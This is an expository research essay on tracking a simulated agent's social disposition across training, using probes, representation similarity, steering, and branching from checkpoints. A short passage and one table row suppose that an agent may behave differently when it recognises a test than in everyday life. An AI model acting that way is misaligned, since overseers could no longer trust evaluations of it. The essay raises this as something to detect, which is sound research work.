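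Tsatsos also measured 38 unrelated directions, such as one for whether a request began with "How". He made this comparison under one of the two kinds of further training, and the unrelated directions rotated by similar amounts. A researcher who finds that the direction for hunger has rotated should make the same comparison, perhaps with directions for the weather or the time of day, before concluding that something social has changed.

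These results may be too optimistic for a lifetime study, because the models had finished their main training before the first probe, whereas a simulated agent starts from random activity. A change in angle can also come from the fitting itself. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied networks that solve puzzles, found that accurate probes for the same target did not always find the same direction when refitted on different data. Fitting several probes at one checkpoint shows how much the angle varies when the agent has not changed.

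A carried-forward probe can also fail in a less serious way. If the agent's average activity shifts, every score may rise so much that the probe classifies all partners as hungry, even though it still ranks the hungry ones higher. This shift doesn't affect the AUC, but it does affect accuracy at a fixed threshold. Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in one collection caught only 19% to 34% in another.

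### Comparing whole representations

Researchers can also measure how much the agent's activity has changed overall, without choosing a concept to look for. A popular method is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for neural networks. It measures the extent to which situations that produced similar activity at one checkpoint still do so at another.

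Let *X* and *Y* hold the activity at the two checkpoints, with one row per situation and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. As *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes, it stays the same if the activity rotates or if all of it grows by the same factor. CKA could therefore remain at 1 after a rotation that makes a carried-forward probe useless.

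CKA is poorly suited to studying social dispositions because strong activity dominates it. For example, suppose an agent has two units and faces four situations, in which the agent and its partner are each either hungry or full. One unit is at +3 when the agent is hungry and −3 when it is full. The other is at +1 when the partner is hungry and −1 when it is full. If the partner's unit later drops to 0 in every situation, CKA between the earlier and later activity is 36² / (√(36² + 4²) × 36), or about 0.994. CKA therefore shows almost no change, although the agent no longer represents its partner's hunger.

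CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that reduced the CKA of two identical representations almost to zero by moving a single data point in one of them, without affecting how well the classes separated. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) also show in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula gives the right answer on average from a sample of units and situations. They propose a related distance that has one.

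For a lifetime study, CKA is most useful as a warning of a large change. The researcher can focus it on the partner by running each situation twice, once with a hungry partner and once with a full one, and comparing only the differences in activity. Every checkpoint should use the same situations and the same number of units.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe's high accuracy can reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the agent represents. A flexible probe with enough training data may infer that a partner is hungry from raw details in the agent's internal activity, such as the partner's posture and the hours since its last meal, even if the agent never combines them. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) argues that a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representations it is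 given.

Their remedy is a control task, in which the same probe learns random labels that the agent has no reason to represent. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe for hunger reaches 91% accuracy on the real labels and 54% on random ones, while a larger, non-linear probe reaches 95% and 83%. The linear probe is better evidence despite its lower accuracy, because its selectivity is 37 points and the larger probe's is only 12. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies, makes this comparison with probes of increasing size to test whether larger probes improve more on the true labels than on shuffled ones.

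The random labels should match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes only detected how far a language model had got in its reasoning. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at that position. The probes beat the second control by about 0.26 to 0.28 AUC on average. If the food-sharing agent's partner is usually hungry by the river, a researcher can likewise shuffle the labels among meetings at the river. If the real probe does no better than this control, it has learned only the location.

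Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74% on a control task that assigned a random label to each distinct word. This made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests suggested the opposite. A representation can contain information that helps to predict even random labels. For example, if an agent recognises its neighbours individually, a probe could easily learn a random label for each one.

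Another check is to fit the probe to the raw observation. If it works just as well there, the agent's network has not made hunger any easier to find. Tsatsos made a similar comparison with classifiers given only the text of each request. The best of them had an AUC of 0.73 on the main test set, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On a second set, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

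### Changing the activity to test its effect

An agent can represent hunger accurately and never use the information. To test for an effect on behaviour, a researcher changes the activity directly while the situation stays the same. Adding a multiple of the probe's weights moves the activity towards "hungry":

*x*′ = *x* + *k**w*

An agent whose sharing depends on this representation should now pass food more often when the partner in front of it is full. Subtracting (*w*·*x* / *w*·*w*)*w* instead removes all activity in the probe's direction, and should make the agent respond less to real hunger.

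*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used such additions to change the plans of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers' probes detected the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The researchers built levels with a short and a long route. The agent normally took the short one, so they added the probes' weights to its activity to make it represent a plan along the long one.

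| Change to the final layer | Success with the probes' weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box along the long route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights, which were about the same size, show how often any disturbance would have this effect. Their success rate in the first row had a standard deviation of nearly 38 percentage points, so a single random direction would have been a poor control. The probes' weights worked less often in the first layer, where they redirected the box in 56% of cases, compared with 32% for random weights.

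The agent may still use the representation even if adding the weights has no effect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the direction that most changes a probe's output need not be the one that most changes a robot's actions, because the part of the network that produces actions may respond differently from the probe. Accounting for that response produced a direction that did steer the robot policy studied in the paper. A researcher should also keep *k* small enough that the activity stays within its normal range, since an agent in a state that never occurs naturally may behave unpredictably.

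The effect should also appear in situations the probe was not trained on. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which changes along directions for other people's beliefs affected language models' answers on both the original task and new ones. For the food-sharing agent, a direction found in meetings over food should also make the agent open a hatch for its partner. If it only makes the agent drop whatever it is holding, the direction represents something other than hunger.

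### Game-playing agents, checkpoint by checkpoint

The AlphaZero study by McGrath and colleagues is an early example of how to probe a network throughout training. The network had 20 main layers of 16,384 units each and trained for a million steps. The researchers refitted their probes at each layer and at many checkpoints, using up to 100,000 chess positions from human games. They kept the positions and the fitting procedure the same, so changes in accuracy had to come from the network. Positions from AlphaZero's own games would have changed along with its style of play.

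Many concepts became easier to detect at about the same point early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run developed in much the same way. The program's values changed on a different schedule. At first its estimate of the outcome depended mainly on material (the pieces each side had left), and king safety and piece mobility became important predictors only much later. Tracking such changes is close to the measurement that a study of sharing needs, although McGrath and colleagues stress that their method shows correlation, not causation.

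Bush and colleagues compared probe accuracy with behaviour during training. They saved their Sokoban agent every million steps for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint, they refitted the probes and counted how many more of 1,000 levels the agent could solve if it had to wait five steps before moving. The agent gained more from waiting at checkpoints where the probes for its plans were more accurate. Plotting the accuracy of a hunger probe against *h* at each checkpoint would similarly show whether sharing rises and falls with the agent's ability to recognise need.

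Information can become harder to detect as training continues. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a network on examples of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world and probed it for the current subgoal. Probe accuracy near the output fell after 100,000 training steps. A researcher who probed only that layer could mistake this drop for forgetting, so a lifetime study should probe every layer.

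*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) is the closest work on social representations. Its agents played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which job its partner did. The reward included no term for the partner's abilities. The researchers tested trained agents with 46 partners in five kitchens and used linear probes to predict each partner's speed from the agent's memory.

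At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent watched its partner work. They did much worse for agents that could not choose their partner's job, worse even than for agents that had trained with only one partner. An agent apparently keeps better track of others when it can use the information. If the food-sharing agent stops sharing, its representation of hunger may therefore decay afterward because the agent no longer uses it. A single late checkpoint would not show which change came first.

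Mon-Williams and colleagues tracked the agents' memory within an episode, not across training, and suggest using more open-ended worlds to study how such representations develop. They trained and tested their probes on different episodes but with the same combinations of partner speeds, so the results do not show how well a probe would work for a new kind of partner.

Better performance may not mean that probes can read more from an agent's internal activity. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied driving agents trained by reinforcement learning on up to 10,000 traffic scenes. Probes on the agents' internal activity predicted which of 64 areas another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, and their scores were compared with those of a probe on the raw input. With more training scenes, the agents drove better and eventually covered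 99% of the distance to their goals, but within each type of trajectory, such as driving straight or turning, the probes' advantage over the raw input hardly changed. In the rare collisions that remained, the probes' signal for the nearby vehicle became strong mainly in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

Better driving is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to represent others better. The comparison is also between separate agents trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show how one agent changes over its life. Jeon and colleagues also changed the network's internal prediction of another vehicle's position, and the agent's plan changed in 37 of 58 cases. They detected the plan with another probe and did not measure actual driving, so this is weaker evidence of an effect on behaviour than the Sokoban experiment.

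These studies show that researchers can track representations through training and sometimes change behaviour by altering them. None of them probed for the value an agent places on another's welfare, so the most important measurement for a study of sharing is still untested.

### Whether separate modules would be easier to read

Byrnes's brain-like design might make that measurement easier. In his theory, learned predictors estimate things such as upcoming reward or the presence of a friend, and each has a fixed output line to the steering subsystem. A researcher would know where to find these outputs and could record them without training a probe.

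Existing agents show some of the benefits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) studied an Overcooked agent with a separate output for the next state of the kitchen. The researchers could tell what the agent expected its partner to do by comparing the partner's current position with the predicted one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trained a separate network to estimate a partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion, using labels from the game itself. The designers chose the meaning of each of the network's outputs in advance. A researcher could read an internalised reward model just as easily, by showing it a partner that has been fed and checking the reward it outputs.

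Even after locating a value in the agent, the researcher still has to find out what it depends on. A value module may give one number for the agent's whole situation, including its partner's welfare, its own hunger and the weather, so the researcher has to vary the partner's state to isolate its effect on that number. The module's input also changes as the agent learns. A frozen module is therefore like a carried-forward probe, while one that keeps learning from real meetings is more like a refitted probe. Byrnes also considers a predictor that learns from its own confident guesses, and is unsure whether it would keep tracking the right target or drift into responding to noise.

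The modules may not be fully separate either. In many agents, training on errors in the value estimate also changes the layers that represent the world, so those layers emphasise whatever the agent values. A hunger probe could then become less accurate because the agent values feeding others less. Designers could prevent this by training the world-model only on prediction, though the agent might perform worse.

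Separate modules would therefore help most with locating a change. If the world-model still predicts that food will relieve the partner's hunger, but the value module responds less to that prediction, the fault lies between the prediction and the value response. If both are unchanged but the agent walks past its hungry partner, the researcher should examine the part that selects actions.

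## Finding the cause of a change by branching the lifetime

Probes can show that an agent values feeding its partner less as it ages, but not why. In a single lifetime, the agent's sharing declines while it is also finding new ways to earn reward and its partner is growing up. A researcher can separate these influences by returning to a checkpoint from before the decline and rerunning the rest of the life several times, changing one factor each time.

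### Possible causes of a fall

Measured sharing can fall for several reasons. For example, the agent may have lost a skill, its values may have changed, or it may understand its partner differently. The partner may also respond differently to food, or a better-rewarded activity may have appeared.

The sixth possibility is that the agent behaves differently in tests than in ordinary life. It can't remember earlier tests, but it may notice that the test corridor looks unlike anywhere it has lived. So the researcher should also count how often the agent feeds hungry neighbours in everyday meetings that resemble the test.

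These causes overlap. If the partner's habits change, the agent earns a different reward for sharing, and its values change as a result. The battery and the probes mostly identify which part of the agent changed, while branches help to identify the cause.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

Biologists have used this method on bacteria. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) investigated an extinction in a long-running laboratory experiment. One population of *E. coli* contained a type that could feed on citrate and a type that could not. The two coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, until the type that could not use citrate died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. The researchers suspected that the citrate eaters had evolved into stronger competitors.

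They had frozen samples along the way, so they could check. They revived 20 copies of the population from generation 43,500 and 20 from generation 40,000, and let each copy evolve for another 500 generations. The vanished type survived in all 40. It could even re-establish itself among citrate eaters from after the extinction. Turner and colleagues concluded that a rare accident, some unnoticed disturbance of the experiment, had wiped it out. (Twenty survivals out of 20 are still compatible with a true extinction rate of up to about 15%.)

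Sharing can also collapse by chance, so a researcher should begin with unchanged branches, which differ from the original life only in their random numbers. If sharing falls in most of them, the fall has a cause worth looking for. If it falls in none, the original collapse was probably due to chance, and explanations based on the agent's rewards or its partner become much less plausible.

The copies also have to start from exactly the same state as the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states of a test environment in which software tools fail at random. Copies with the same random seed agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they departed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states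 had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the error. A lifetime study therefore needs one exact replay to compare with the recorded life, and several branches with new random numbers to measure how much outcomes vary by chance.

After that come the branches with a change:

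- **Freeze value updates.** The agent keeps the values it had at the checkpoint while the rest of it goes on learning. If sharing holds up, the fall ran through the agent's values. If it falls anyway, the result is harder to interpret, since frozen values can stop working properly when the world-model beneath them changes.
- **Remove the social reward**, for instance by setting the coupling to zero. If sharing falls further than in the unchanged branches, the social reward was still supporting some of it.
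- **Remove the competing reward.** Sharing should hold up if the agent gave it up for something better paid.
- **Restore the early partners.** The checkpoint already contains them, so the researcher only has to stop them from learning.
- **Replay early experience.** This protects the agent against forgetting, but recorded meetings also carry the old rewards, so replay can keep sharing alive after the world has stopped rewarding it.

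An intervention can disturb an agent in ways unrelated to the intervention's purpose. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) describes experiments that paused a network's updates from exact checkpoints, and negative controls that changed only a limit on gradient size. For the food-sharing agent, a comparable control might change the colour of the storehouse.

Branches also give a fairer comparison than separate lives. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) reports that language models trained from scratch at a low and a high learning rate differed by 0.169 on a measure of how much memory of past updates suited them. When pairs of branches were trained at the two rates from a shared checkpoint on identical data, they differed by 0.073, so less than half of the original difference came from the current learning rate. With eight pairs, the result was only just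 statistically significant. Comparing an agent raised in plenty with one raised in scarcity would have the same weakness as comparing models trained from scratch, because it would mix the effects of current conditions with those of the agents' whole upbringings.

### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Battery | Probes | Branch in which sharing holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The agent also fails when the same actions benefit only itself | Hunger is readable, and the agent still values its relief | Early experience replayed |
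| Altered values | The agent passes the skill controls but ignores a partner starving beside it | Hunger is readable, but its relief has lost value | Value updates frozen |
| Altered understanding | The agent misses hunger, or feeds only partners whose need is obvious | The hunger probe fails, or the agent expects less hunger | Early experience replayed, if the agent forgot how to recognise hunger; early partners restored, if it learned that they need less |
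| Changed partners | Sharing falls most with the partners that changed | The agent expects a different response from those partners | Early partners restored |
| Changed incentives | Sharing falls most where the new activity is available | The new activity has gained value | Competing reward removed |
| Different conduct in tests | Test scores and everyday sharing disagree | A probe separates tests from matching everyday scenes | None, because the disagreement remains |

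More than one row can apply to the same agent. When an agent's partner has changed, the agent's values will often have changed too, and then both the frozen branch and the branch with early partners will preserve its sharing.

### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose the agent's food sharing declined between 10 and 20 million steps. During that time, a storehouse opened that rewards the agent for every portion it deposits. The agent's partner also learned to bury food and eat it much later, so handing over food relieves little hunger at the time and earns the agent very little reward.

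The researcher runs ten branches of each kind from the checkpoint at 10 million steps, where the strength *h* was 0.70. In the original life, *h* ended at 0.20. The table gives invented averages at 20 million steps.

| Branch | Strength *h* | Difference from unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.22 | |
| Value updates frozen | 0.66 | +0.44 |
| Social reward removed | 0.04 | −0.18 |
| Storehouse reward removed | 0.35 | +0.13 |
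| Early partner restored | 0.41 | +0.19 |
| Early experience replayed | 0.38 | +0.16 |
| Storehouse reward removed and early partner restored | 0.68 | +0.46 |

The standard deviation among branches of the same kind is 0.08. With ten branches of each kind, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two kinds is also about 0.08, so chance alone is unlikely to explain any row. All ten unchanged branches ended between 0.10 and 0.34, so the fall is unlikely to have been an accident.

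Freezing the agent's values preserved nearly all of its sharing, as expected from the probes. Removing the social reward ended almost all the remaining sharing, so the coupling was still supporting it. Replay also helped, probably by reminding agents of a time when the partner ate at once. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because agents in the unchanged branches passed every skill control and recognised hunger.

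The storehouse and the partner's new habit each explain part of the fall. Removing them separately raises *h* by 0.13 and 0.19, a total of 0.32, but removing both raises it by 0.46. The remaining 0.14, give or take 0.10, is an interaction. When the partner buries its food, sharing is less rewarding than almost any other activity, and the storehouse is more rewarding than sharing even when the partner eats at once. A researcher who tried only one change at a time would have explained about two thirds of the fall and might have looked for a third cause.

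### Partners that also learn

The example of the partner that buries food is invented, but partners that learn do change what an agent finds worthwhile. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes the difficulty as a non-stationary environment, one that keeps changing for each agent because the other agents are learning too.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, studied this with populations of 16 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In every episode, each agent saw every other agent's last move, chose a partner and played one game with it.

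Each agent had one of nine kinds of reward, which stayed fixed throughout. A selfish agent earned its own points. A utilitarian agent earned the pair's combined points, an equality agent earned more the closer the two scores were, and a kindness agent earned 5 for every act of cooperation. A "deontological" agent lost 5 whenever it defected against a partner that had cooperated last time. The other four kinds reversed these social rewards. Each of nine populations had eight agents of one kind and one agent of each of the other kinds, and the researchers ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

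The selfish agents all had the same reward function and differed only in the populations they learned in. In most populations, they learned to defect nearly always. With a utilitarian majority, they cooperated more at first, but their cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half. With an equality majority, a selfish agent still cooperated about 40% of the time at the end.

More cooperative partners did not simply produce more cooperation. Around 70% of players in the utilitarian population were cooperating by the end, but the equality agents cooperated only about 40% of the time, because mutual defection is as equal an outcome as mutual cooperation. Tennant and colleagues infer that the selfish agent's rate followed that of its equality partners. But they report an average over 20 runs, and an average of 40% could also come from a mix of runs where nearly everyone cooperated and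 runs where hardly anyone did.

Conduct could also dip and recover. In the population with a kindness majority, cooperation reached about 70% early on, dropped to about 60% around episode 9,000, and recovered to a stable 70% by about episode 13,000, so a study that stopped at episode 9,000 would have reported a decline. The researchers attribute the dip to a period when agents were more likely to choose defectors as partners, which ended once many agents had learned to avoid them.

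The deontological agents cooperated almost all the time, but when they were in the majority they preferred to play with aggressive agents that exploited them. Their rule only forbade defecting against a cooperator, so they were least likely to break it with a partner that defected. These agents would have scored very well on a test that assigned their partners, so a test battery should also let the agent choose its partners.

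Tennant and colleagues compared populations that were separate from the start, so their results combine the effect of current partners with that of upbringing. A branch could separate the two by moving a copy of the selfish agent out of the equality population and timing how long its cooperation lasts. The cooperation might not last long, since these agents learned only from their latest episode and didn't replay older experience.

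Partner choice is worth changing in a branch. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) found that cooperation can emerge even among purely selfish learners if they can choose whom to play with. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), populations that could punish defectors but not choose partners seemed to cooperate more for a while, but then free-riding increased.

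An agent may also carry its history with others in its memory instead of its weights. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment from *The Memory Curse* (2026) in which language models played 80 rounds of a social dilemma. Replacing most of the remembered rounds with invented cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%, though weaker models recovered less. The model's weights had not changed, so its remembered history must have been holding cooperation down. Swapping an agent's memories takes much less compute than rerunning half its life, so a researcher could try it first.

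### Whether lost sharing can return

Branches from before the fall show how a researcher could have prevented it, but the researcher has to work with the agent as it is now to find out whether it still has some of its old disposition.

Animal research gives good reason to check. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone freezes when it hears the tone. If the tone keeps sounding without a shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call extinction. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classical theory of such learning, works like the value update and therefore predicts that extinction erases what the animal learned. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers now widely accept that this prediction is wrong, because the response can come back in three ways:

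- In **spontaneous recovery**, it returns after some time has passed.
- In **renewal**, it returns in a different place from the one where extinction happened. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* notes that this can be the place of the original learning or somewhere entirely new.
- In **reinstatement**, it returns after a reminder, such as a shock without the tone. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* adds that the reminder works better in the place where the test will happen.

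Animals that behave alike after extinction may still differ in what they retain. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, researchers taught mice to fear a sound and, 30 days later, extinguished the fear in four groups of nine or ten. They gave every group extra extinction training so that all the mice froze equally little by the end. One group had spent five minutes in a novel arena two hours before a session that combined a reminder of the sound with extinction. Fear did not return in these mice in any of three tests, including one a month later, and the researchers concluded that the procedure had prevented its return.

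One kind of recovery test isn't enough. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* cites evidence that damage to the fornix, a bundle of nerve fibres, can abolish reinstatement but leave renewal and spontaneous recovery intact. Damage to the hippocampus can abolish renewal but not reinstatement.

The researcher can run versions of all three tests on the food-sharing agent. For renewal, the researcher puts it back in the meadow where it first learned to share, then somewhere new. For reinstatement, a machine feeds the partner while the agent watches, and the agent receives the partner's relief as reward without having acted. A second agent that never learned to share gets the same treatment, to check whether the reminder itself teaches sharing. Researchers who study fear face a similar problem, since an animal may fear the room rather than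 the tone. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot* recommends reporting how much the animal freezes just before the tone as well as during it. Here, the equivalent baseline is how often the agent gives food to partners who are already full.

Testing for spontaneous recovery requires the agent to go on living and learning without its partner, because a saved copy does not change with time. Something like recovery can then happen even in an artificial network. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), Zhou taught a small language model invented facts and then trained it on thousands of others. The model's preference for the right answers, measured on a logarithmic scale relative to facts it had never learned, fell to about 0.4 after roughly 100 steps. It was back above 1 by step 250, although the model had not practised the old facts. Checkpoints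 spaced too widely missed the low point.

If sharing returns in any of these tests, the agent had kept part of the disposition. Otherwise, the disposition may be gone, or the tests may have been too weak to bring sharing back.

### Savings

A more sensitive test is to teach the agent to share again and see how long it takes. Hermann Ebbinghaus used relearning to measure memory in the 19th century, and *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) notes that it was psychology's first formal measure of forgetting. Savings are the share of the original learning that the old agent can skip:

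savings = 1 − (meetings the old agent needs / meetings a fresh agent needs)

If a fresh agent needs 400 rewarded meetings to reach an *h* of 0.60 and the old agent needs 250, savings are 38%.

A head start can produce savings by itself. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent whose value for sharing has dropped to 0.35 needs 12 rewarded deliveries to bring it back to 0.8, while a fresh agent that starts from zero needs 16. The old agent saves 25%, although all it has kept is the 0.35 that an ordinary test could already detect. The fresh agent also has to learn to walk, carry food and recognise hunger, which inflates the savings further. Loss of plasticity reduces the savings by slowing the old agent's relearning.

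Zhou's experiment deals with most of these problems. The model had learned some facts correctly. For others, it had seen the same names and answers but never the connection between them, and for a third set it had learned a wrong answer. Zhou then taught the model the correct answers and measured improvement from each fact's starting point. The model relearned facts it had once known faster than it learned those it had never known, even after adjustment for their head start. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question probably doesn't explain the faster relearning.

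The saving was about 0.7 of an update, or roughly 18% of the nearly four updates needed to teach a new fact. This result comes from one small model and three random seeds, and a fact is much simpler than a disposition. For the food-sharing agent, the equivalent comparison is with an agent that lived just as long in the same world and learned to carry food to the hatch, but never earned a reward for feeding a partner.

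A harmful disposition can leave savings too. An agent that has stopped robbing strangers may relearn it quickly.

### Chance, cost and combined causes

Branches drift apart even when nobody changes anything important. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical networks diverge, and that this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on.

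Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, disturbed a small language model very slightly at different checkpoints and then trained both versions on identical data. After 1,000 more steps, the two versions disagreed on about 27% of their top predictions if the disturbance came at step 2,000, but on only 1–1.5% if it came at step 4,000. In both cases, the two versions had almost the same average error. The sensitive checkpoints came at different times in runs with other random seeds, so a researcher has to measure the spread among unchanged branches at every checkpoint used for branching. Food-sharing agents will probably diverge more than these models did, because their data cannot stay identical once they act differently.

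The margin for calling two branches equivalent has to allow for the spread between random seeds. Zhou had planned to treat two histories as equivalent if the distance between the model's answers was less than 0.03. But models with the same history and different random seeds differed by 0.04, so they would have failed this test.

The amount of computing needed grows quickly. The worked case took 70 branches of half a lifetime each, or 35 lifetimes of computing. Testing every combination of the five changes would take 32 kinds of branch and 160 lifetimes. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for robots, saves computing by running four branches from each checkpoint and raising the number to 16 only where the result is close to the decision threshold. A lifetime study could do the same, provided the researcher fixes the rule in advance and doesn't keep adding branches until the results support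 a preferred explanation.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) cautions that a fork does not prove a cause by itself, and that a study must declare its assumptions, repeats and possible confounders. For example, closing the storehouse removes a reward but also gives the agent more free time near its partner. Giving the agent the same reward wherever it is would help to separate the two effects.

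Every branch also inherits whatever happened before its checkpoint. If an early quarrel had already made the agent's decline likely, changing its later life might do little, and the researcher would have to branch from an earlier checkpoint. Suppose sharing later collapses in nine of ten unchanged branches from 8 million steps, but in only two of ten from 6 million. Something between those checkpoints probably made the collapse likely, and the researcher can look for it in the record of that period. The explanation would apply only to this agent, because all the branches share its early history. A claim about the design requires repeating the experiment in several independent lifetimes.
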